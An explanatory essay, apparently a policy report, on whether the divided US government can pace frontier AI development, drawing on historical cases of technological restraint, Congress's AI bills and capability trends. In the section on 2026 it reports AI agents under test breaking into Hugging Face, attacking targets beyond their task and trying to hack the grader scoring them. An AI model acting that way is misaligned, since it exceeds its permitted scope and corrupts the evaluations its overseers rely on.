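# Can a Decentralised Democracy Direct the Pace of AI Development? State Capacity, Licensing, Compute Governance and an International Agency

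## What would it mean for a democracy to direct the pace of AI?

Private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and elected governments have had little say in how quickly those systems improve. Many researchers and legislators, and lately the heads of several of the companies, want governments to have more. Others expect that a government that tried to control the pace would fail or let a rival take the lead. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about how much a government with divided powers can learn about a technology it does not own, and whether it can make and enforce decisions about it.

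Pace here means how fast the capabilities of the best AI models improve. Direction means which capabilities and uses developers work on first or most. A government that funds models that design medicines, and makes developers liable for models that write malicious software, affects direction but may not change the overall pace. Requiring every developer to wait three months between training a model and using it would affect pace. The two are sometimes hard to separate, because a model uses largely the same skill to break into a computer as to write good code. Governments can also increase the pace, for instance by approving power stations and data centres faster.

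The pace of AI development is hard to measure. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*), but nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have been. A rule therefore has to regulate a measurable proxy, such as the computing power a developer uses or the weeks it spends on tests.

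### Training, internal use and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its developer trains it by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at predicting text and carrying out tasks. The weights are the finished product, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers measure as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A training run uses a very large number of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months.

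A government could intervene during training, before the model is finished. It could also intervene during internal use, when the developer's own staff and systems are using a working model that has not been released. Or it could wait until release, when customers get access or, if the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

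Release is the stage that the public sees, and companies built their early safety rules around it. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* covers a statement in which Altman conceded that the older company frameworks dealt mainly with finished models and said the industry now has to attend to what happens during development. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

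Internal use matters more as models take over the work of building models. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems, so each model's successor may arrive sooner and be better at building the next one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Recursive self-improvement can happen before a release, so a government that looks only at released models could miss the period in which the pace changes most.

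### Power in many hands

The United States is the main case, because most frontier developers are there, and it is a decentralised state in three different respects.

At the national level in the United States, Congress writes the laws, the president carries them out and can veto them, and judges can strike them down. The elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats control of the next Congress, while Donald Trump, a Republican who dislikes AI regulation, remains president, so an ordinary bill on AI will need the approval of both. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, described several bills and drafts in circulation, with no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

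The fifty states also hold power, and several have passed their own AI laws. Congress could preempt these by passing a national law that displaces state laws on the same matter, but CityNews reported that lawmakers had not agreed on whether to do so.

Companies own the model weights, employ the engineers and control most of the computing power. A government official must ask a company's employees what an unreleased model can do, and needs legal power to make the company stop.

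Other governments have different powers and constraints. A British government with a majority in Parliament can legislate with little obstruction, but few frontier developers are based in Britain. The European Union divides authority between its institutions and its member states. China's leadership faces no opposition party or independent court, though it too depends on companies to build the models.

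### What made the question urgent in 2026

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and they tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

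The agents were in a test and were not serving customers, so a rule that covered only what the public may use would not have applied to that test.

Amodei published that essay on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and he gave two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of "AI’s growing ability to build the next generation of AI". His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei granted that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that misbehaved in the same way could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This fear depends on his view that capabilities will keep accelerating. He also wrote that similar but milder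 incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do on its own. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, paying attention to how compliance could be verified. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

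Companies can begin the plan by themselves, but each step depends more on the state than the one before, and the last is entirely up to governments. Amodei wanted governments to require the other companies to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He noted that some kinds of coordination between competitors are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Rivals agreed unusually quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* collected their replies. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though details still had to be settled. Endorsing an essay is easy, and of the three only Altman made a specific commitment. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most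 of the chips for AI, disagreed and has called the risks overblown.

Trump rejected the call within two days. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, and "whoever wins AI wins" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Raj reported that he also conceded on that occasion that the country could put some guardrails on AI. Trump was harsher in his posts of 14 September. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His vice president, J. D. Vance, found it odd that companies were begging for regulation and spoke of "a Trojan horse". People outside the White House were suspicious too. The newsletter writer Alberto, who thinks Amodei is mostly honest, noted that interpretations of the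 essay ranged from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's sale of shares to a half-measure that falls far short of stopping the technology.

Later in September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk, signed a voluntary accord on internal and external auditors.

China responded in two ways. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb Chinese AI. The charge had some basis, since Amodei had also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned on 14 September that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)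 by Xinhua, the state news agency. A day later he was milder. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", with the United Nations as the main channel. Neither the newspaper nor the ministry accepted a slowdown, but the ministry left more room for talks.

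### Two older difficulties

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive.

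The September 2026 dispute shows both halves of the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that today's models are informative, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But the economy has since come to rely on AI, and on the Monday after the essay Trump wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Business Standard reported that shares slipped that day at the prospect of slower building, and that the construction boom accounts for a large share of American growth in Trump's second term.

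Collingridge advised making decisions that remain easy to correct instead of relying on foresight. By that standard, delaying a model's release is a small risk because a government can lift the delay, while publishing the weights of a dangerous model is a very large one because they cannot be recalled. Pacing can be understood as an attempt to lengthen the time between learning what a technology does and becoming dependent on it, which helps only if somebody uses that time to learn.

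The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different objection to central direction. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts a central planner would need exist only in fragments, held by people who know their own circumstances. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without needing to know why the price rose. A planning office would have to gather what these users know, and much of that knowledge could not be recorded as statistics.

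Hayek was writing about planning an economy, and his point applies strongly to directing the uses of AI but less to setting its pace. An official who ranks those uses by merit would have to know what hospitals, farms and small firms could do with AI. Knowledge of what the newest models can do, by contrast, is concentrated in a few companies, where inspectors could in principle go and look, though knowledge of what users would lose by waiting for a better model is still dispersed. The companies' own knowledge also has limits. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents went after targets outside their task.

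### What directing the pace requires

State capacity is a government's ability to find out what is happening, decide what to do, enforce the decision and sustain it. A government needs all four abilities to direct the pace of AI, since strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. The following sections assess each of these abilities.

Finding out means knowing what models can do, including models in training or internal use, early enough to act.

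Deciding means reaching a lawful decision while it is still relevant. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that the House of Representatives had only one week between Amodei's essay and leaving for the elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed.

To enforce a decision, a government needs legal power over unwilling companies and the skill to notice when they don't comply. The voluntary accord does not provide that power. WLRN reported that the Frontier Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

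Sustaining the decision means keeping to it while others press ahead. In July, before the essay appeared, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, which they said the world does not yet have, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

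The main proposals for supplying what is missing are licensing, compute governance and an international agency. Licensing would forbid a developer to train, use or release a model without official permission. Compute governance would regulate AI through the chips and data centres it needs, which are easier to find and count than ideas or software. An international agency would set limits for several countries at once and check that each complies. OpenAI moved some way towards this last proposal on 21 September, when it called for an American-led global coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*).

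## Have democracies slowed or steered powerful technologies before?

Elected governments have slowed several technologies and hurried others along, sometimes deliberately. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* where somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes technologies that people delayed or dropped for any reason. Maas has a longlist of about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more analysis. AI Impacts and Maas both looked for cases of restraint, so their collections are evidence of how restraint comes about but weak evidence of how often it does.

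### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that she and Berg dropped the experiment after a scientist elsewhere objected. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to defer certain kinds of experiment until a conference could assess the danger. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), everybody complied, even those who disagreed.

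The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. More than 140 scientists attended from the United States and twelve other countries, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The scientists ended the pause after about seven months and recommended stricter safety measures for experiments they suspected were more hazardous.

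The federal government then enforced these ideas through research grants. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that bound only the researchers it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Congress considered bills ranging from a total moratorium to laboratory licences, but none reached the floor of either house. As evidence of safety accumulated, the NIH relaxed its rules, and in 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies.

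LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, estimated that the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most. He gave the figure in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time. Walters thought the guidelines worked partly because most of the money for this research was federal, so scientists who broke them risked losing their grants. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used the technique on two patients without authorisation in 1980, the NIH penalised him through both his existing grants and his applications for new ones.

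Commercial pressure was already straining the system. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the breach, and only later destroyed them.

Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a small field can pause for some months, but weaker evidence about longer pauses. The feared hazards turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody learned whether the precautions would have contained a real one. Grace also thinks it is unclear whether the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field on suspicion alone, given that they wanted to resume their experiments and keep legislators away.

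### Supersonic airliners, 1971

In 1963 the American government agreed to pay for most of the development of a supersonic passenger aircraft, and it later chose Boeing to build it. Opponents objected to the cost and the sonic boom, and late in the debate some scientists warned of damage to the upper atmosphere. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, the Senate by 51 to 46. They did so even though President Nixon wanted to continue and the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership were already flying prototypes.

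Congress needed no inspectors to enforce its decision to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, because Boeing could not afford the aircraft without public money and cancelled it. Foreign rivals continued but gained little. Only fourteen Concordes ever flew for airlines, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over its land, which closed off routes that Concorde might have served. A country with a large market can thus reduce what its rivals earn from a technology it has given up.

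### Nuclear power: a slowdown that nobody clearly chose

American nuclear power slowed far more, but it is much harder to say who decided to slow it. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the authorities had to examine each plant's environmental effects properly before licensing it. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave the regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Safety requirements multiplied, and some changed while plants were already under construction.

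AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Apart from two units in Georgia begun in 2013, no American reactor begun after 1978 had entered service by the time of the study. Existing plants still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity.

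Regulation was only one cause of the slowdown. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took a decade to finish. AI Impacts does not know whether opponents used safety rules to slow the industry on purpose or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built a plant. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes the second mechanism. A regulator takes the blame for approvals that go wrong and gets little credit for those that go well, so it leans towards refusal even when no politician has asked it to.

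Nobody voted on whether to accept the losses from the slowdown in nuclear power. AI Impacts assumes that, under different rules, the United States could have generated a fifth of its electricity (about 800 million megawatt-hours a year) from nuclear power instead of coal, at $20 less per megawatt-hour. By the group's estimate, this would have saved $16 billion a year and prevented up to 20,000 premature deaths a year from air pollution. The savings figure is rough because it depends on American builders reducing their costs to South Korean levels, and it nearly disappears if nuclear power is compared with cheap natural gas instead of coal.

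Some European democracies made deliberate decisions about nuclear power. France chose it after 1973, without a parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after Chernobyl, and closed all its plants by 1990. Germany's government decided on a phase-out in 2011, after Fukushima. The Italian and German choices may have been mistaken, but voters knew who had made them and could punish those responsible or reverse the choices, while Americans who disliked their own country's nuclear slowdown had no comparable decision to overturn.

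The slowdown also reinforced itself. Firms normally learn to build a technology more cheaply as they build more of it. Korzekwa argues that American firms lost this chance to learn, which kept reactors expensive and so kept orders low. He is unsure whether the same would happen with AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable with very little deployment. Using models internally is one way to do this.

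### Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1998–2004

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, although no law imposed a halt. Each new crop needed authorisation, which a minority of member governments could hold up. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would do so until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing such products. Approvals resumed shortly after those rules took effect.

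American farmers carried on, and by 2004 they planted modified varieties on about 85% of their soybean acreage. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the Union to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. The moratorium had ended by then, but its effect in Europe continued, and for years afterwards a single insect-resistant maize was almost the only modified crop that European farmers grew. Europe kept importing modified soybeans for animal feed. The Union could decide what its own farmers planted, but it had very little influence on how fast the technology spread elsewhere.

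AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists modified crops as a plausible case that the group has not investigated, so it gives no estimates of the value forgone comparable to those for nuclear power.

### Encryption, 1993–2000

The clearest failure is the American attempt to control encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device designed by the National Security Agency to scramble telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and combine them to listen to the calls.

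Use of the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside government wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data police needed to identify the right key, and so encrypt messages without giving police access to them. The administration had abandoned the chip by 1996.

United States export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, and for most of the 1990s companies could generally sell mass-market software abroad only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a Berkeley student used a network of workstations to find one in three and a half hours. Meanwhile, foreign programmers wrote their own strong encryption. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that the controls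 were losing them sales without achieving anything, and the government lifted most of them in January 2000.

The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption. Many people outside the United States used weak encryption for years because American browsers sold abroad contained it. But the people the government most wanted to overhear could easily get strong encryption. Homeland Security Newswire's September 2026 article *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites both Asilomar and the cryptography policy when it says that governments and researchers often manage new risks, but the cryptography policy does not support that claim. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers a better rule, which is that regulation can prevent an innovation much more easily than it can prevent the spread of one that already exists.

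### Governments in a hurry

States have a stronger record of speeding technologies up than of slowing them down. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the government to actively shape AI, lists nuclear fission, spaceflight and mRNA as technologies whose course the United States changed.

The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, after spending about $2 billion. It did not know which method of making bomb material would work, so it built huge plants for several at once and accepted that some of the money would be wasted. Most members of Congress did not know what they were funding.

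Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, used a similar method with private companies. The government backed several Covid vaccines and paid for doses and factories before trials had shown which vaccines worked. American regulators authorised two by mid-December, less than a year after scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. Distribution was less successful. Clinics had given only about 3 million doses by the end of 2020, when the target was 20 million vaccinated people.

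Medical ethics slowed the same vaccines. Researchers could have tested them sooner through "challenge trials", which involve deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before the West did, though AI Impacts judges those vaccines less effective.

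Governments also did much to bring about AI. American military and space programmes bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits in the early 1960s, when few other customers could afford them. The Pentagon's research agency funded AI research for decades. In the 1990s, national laboratories worked with chip companies on the kind of lithography now used to make the most advanced chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion in subsidies for American chip factories.

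The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023) draws on more recent policy to dispute the usual view that law lags behind technology. Governments have published strategies to promote AI since at least 2017, and in May 2023 the National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven research institutes. The essay is right about the history but overstates the importance of the recent programmes. Microsoft had just put $10 billion into OpenAI, about seventy times the NSF's sum. Public money helped to create the field, but it no longer gives a government the leverage that the NIH had over biologists in 1976.

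### When restraint held

The table compares the cases on features that plausibly affect whether restraint lasts, with frontier AI in the last row.

| Case | Number of actors | Cost of entry | Visibility of the activity | Military or commercial value | Did rivals continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Small research community, one main funder | Low | Low, except to colleagues | Commercial value just emerging | Mostly no; foreign laboratories paused too |
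| Supersonic airliners, 1971 | One American builder, two foreign programmes | Very high | High | Prestige; doubtful profits | Yes, with little gain |
| US nuclear power, 1970s on | A few reactor makers, dozens of utilities | Very high | High | High commercial value | Yes, France above all |
| Modified crops in the EU, 1998–2004 | A few seed companies, many farmers | High to develop, low to plant | High; laboratories can test crops | Moderate commercial value | Yes, mainly in the Americas |
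| Encryption, 1993–2000 | Thousands of programmers | Very low | Very low | High for both | Yes |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | One state programme, few rivals | Very high | Large sites, secret purpose | Very high military value | Yes; the Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949 |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Several vaccine makers | High | High | High commercial and public value | Yes |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A handful of leaders, many followers | Very high to lead, low to copy weights | Data centres visible, their use much less so | High for both | No general slowdown to test it |

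At the training stage, frontier AI most resembles nuclear power, because few organisations can afford it and it requires large buildings and a great deal of electricity. But an inspector can recognise a reactor under construction, while Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, encryption is the closer comparison, because people can copy the files across borders without officials seeing them.

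As with recombinant DNA, the alarm about AI came from inside the field. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six roughly comparable cases of private actors restraining themselves. Restraint was more likely where the risk was salient, the field was small, respected scientists supported the effort and the government seemed ready to step in. After the Hugging Face incident, frontier AI arguably meets the first three conditions, but Trump's rejection of a slowdown weakens the fourth. AI developers also face commercial competition, which biology only began to face in 1977. Homeland Security Newswire observes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back".

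Like supersonic airliners, AI has foreign competitors, which gives opponents of stopping a ready argument, but AI companies do not depend on public funding that is voted on each year. Like genetically modified crops, AI depends on large markets, so a government can keep a product out of its own territory without affecting how fast others improve it. AI resembles the Manhattan Project in its military rivalry and the scale of investment. Operation Warp Speed is the closer model for a government that wants to influence private AI developers by being a large customer.

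Much also depended on what happened if the government did nothing. Without a vote of funds, the American airliner would have been cancelled, and without a permit nobody could operate a reactor or sell a modified seed in Europe. Opponents in a divided system therefore only had to block the funding or the permit. For the Clipper chip to succeed, however, the administration had to get millions of people to adopt something they could ignore. AI developers in the United States may train a new model unless a rule forbids it, so divided power currently favours those who want to continue.

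Slowing AI as much as nuclear power was slowed might not be enough. Two reactors are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that builds half as many roughly halves its risk. Korzekwa notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, and in that case halving the number of developers would not halve the danger.

### Were only unimportant technologies restrained?

Sceptics can object that states give up only technologies they do not much want. The American airliner is a good example. Its foreign rivals lost money, and Congress gave up little by stopping the project.

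Maas's Verfassungsblog essay takes its examples of restraint from weapons development. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust, and the United States turned down nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences. He adds that hindsight misleads people, who remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they cancelled, or assume that a cancelled weapon could never have worked. He argues that in a few cases the motive really was treaty commitments, public pressure or concern about risk.

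This refutes the claim that states never give up strategic technologies, but many of his examples are weaker than they look. He concedes that cost, redundancy and doubts about feasibility explain some of them. He attributes the decline of early electric cars, a civilian case, to a preference for petrol engines because they seemed masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. The United States had promised to protect several of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons, such as South Korea, and had also put pressure on them.

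Biological weapons are a harder test, because a leading military power gave them up while its main rival did not. Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The treaty that bans such weapons came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. The United States still kept to its decision, but it had a nuclear arsenal and did not think it needed biological weapons for deterrence.

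AI Impacts describes cases with far more money at stake. It estimates the possible benefit of geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has nevertheless prevented most research on it. The main weakness of this evidence, which Korzekwa acknowledges, is that it is unclear whether anybody could have kept the gains. A cooler planet benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing, and a vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier.

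The objection therefore holds in a narrower form. Societies have forgone enormous benefits, but these cases include no clear example of a leading state giving up an advantage that it expected to keep for itself, could not replace, and believed a rival was about to seize. Many people in Washington see AI as that kind of advantage. Maas also lists features that made it easier for a single country to stop, including a long development period without profitable products and control of the whole technology by one institution. AI has neither feature, since its developers sell each model while they build the next and no single institution controls the technology.

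## Can a divided government decide in time?

Congress stopped the supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it. Passing a law on AI is harder because many people have to agree on something new. The political scientist George Tsebelis explained why in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy, so the existing policy stays unless they all prefer the same alternative. The more of them there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they will all accept.

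Tsebelis counts three veto players in American lawmaking: the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, present law stands at 2, and each player prefers the law closest to its ideal. A House that wants 8 and a Senate that wants 6 would both accept a law at 7. But a president who wants 3 would reject anything above 4 because it would be further from 3 than present law is, so the law can move to 4 at most. If the president wants 1, the law cannot become stricter at all unless two thirds of each chamber override him. A fourth veto player who wanted 5 would make no difference, since it would accept every change the other three accept.

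A bill on two subjects gives the players more room to compromise, because each can give way on the subject it cares about less. The theory is better at predicting how much a policy can change than how long the change will take. Tsebelis also concludes that officials and judges have more freedom where legislators find it hard to agree, because legislators can't easily overrule them.

### The Great American AI Act

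On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would face national safety duties, and in return Congress would, for three years, preempt state laws on how companies build models. The demand for preemption came mainly from Republicans and the technology industry. The sponsors argued in a joint article that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

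The draft also dealt with research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and job training. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill on all this would have gone to as many as eight House committees, since each has jurisdiction over certain subjects. The sponsors therefore split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee that handled its subject.

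The House Science Committee acted quickly. It sent ten AI bills to the full House on 25 June (House Science Committee Democrats, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*) and another, on international AI standards, on 21 July (House Science Committee, *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326*, 2026). Most of the June votes were unanimous (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but the committee had put off some of the hardest questions. One bill would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that works on AI testing, with $20 million a year. Obernolte called that insufficient, proposed $100 million, and then withdrew his amendment. Luz Rivas, a Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centres if she offered an amendment about their effects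 on nearby communities.

The sponsors put the safety duties and the preemption clause into the FRONTIER Act. Three sponsors from each party filed the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had divided the draft to fit the committees, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House still referred the bill to both Energy and Commerce, which came first, and Science, for the parts in its jurisdiction.

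By 17 September none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Saxena reported that Obernolte that day called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, after which Congress might recombine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December.

After the elections, with her party about to control both chambers, Trahan had less reason to give Republicans what they wanted on state law. The July text would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones. At the end of the month she still had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*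 (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version also adds audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

By early December the bill had still not passed. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so unless the House and Senate act within weeks, supporters will have to file a new one. Trahan's rewrite suits the incoming House majority, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Trump can also veto any bill that passes. In his legislative framework of March 2026 he asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and floor preemption would remove much of what supporters could offer him in exchange for safety duties. Trahan may expect to soften her rewrite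 in negotiations.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists proposals that compete with her bill, from mandatory shutdown mechanisms to a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities). Democrats could reduce the number of gatekeepers by creating one committee for AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, has not ruled out a special panel. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to draft AI bills and advise Congress quickly after incidents, but a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor.

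### Nine doublings

METR, an American research group, measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. If time horizons double every four months, they will double nine times, a 512-fold increase, during the three years that a law might take. For example, a time horizon of 16 hours when a legislator first drafted the law would grow to 8,192 hours, or about four years of a person's working time, by the time the law took effect.

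The four-month figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar figure of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's results for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Over three years, time horizons would grow about 48-fold at the 196-day rate and about 5,000-fold at the 89-day rate. METR later lowered its values for some recent models by up to a fifth, and in May it said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The comparison therefore extends an uncertain trend well beyond what METR can currently test.

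Even if the trend holds, a late law can be useful. METR's tasks come largely from software work, and a model that can do tasks 512 times as long is not necessarily 512 times as dangerous. A duty to admit auditors or report incidents applies to whatever model a company has at the time, and may be more valuable when models are more capable. Delay is harmful mostly because a later law cannot undo some things, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights.

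Specific numbers in a law go out of date sooner than general requirements. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and nobody knows how well that threshold will identify the most capable models in 2029. Congress cannot pass a new statute for each generation of models, so it would need to let an agency update these numbers.

### Fifty other legislatures

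The states have moved faster than Congress. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made large developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. Tam's *United States* summarises the main state laws. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

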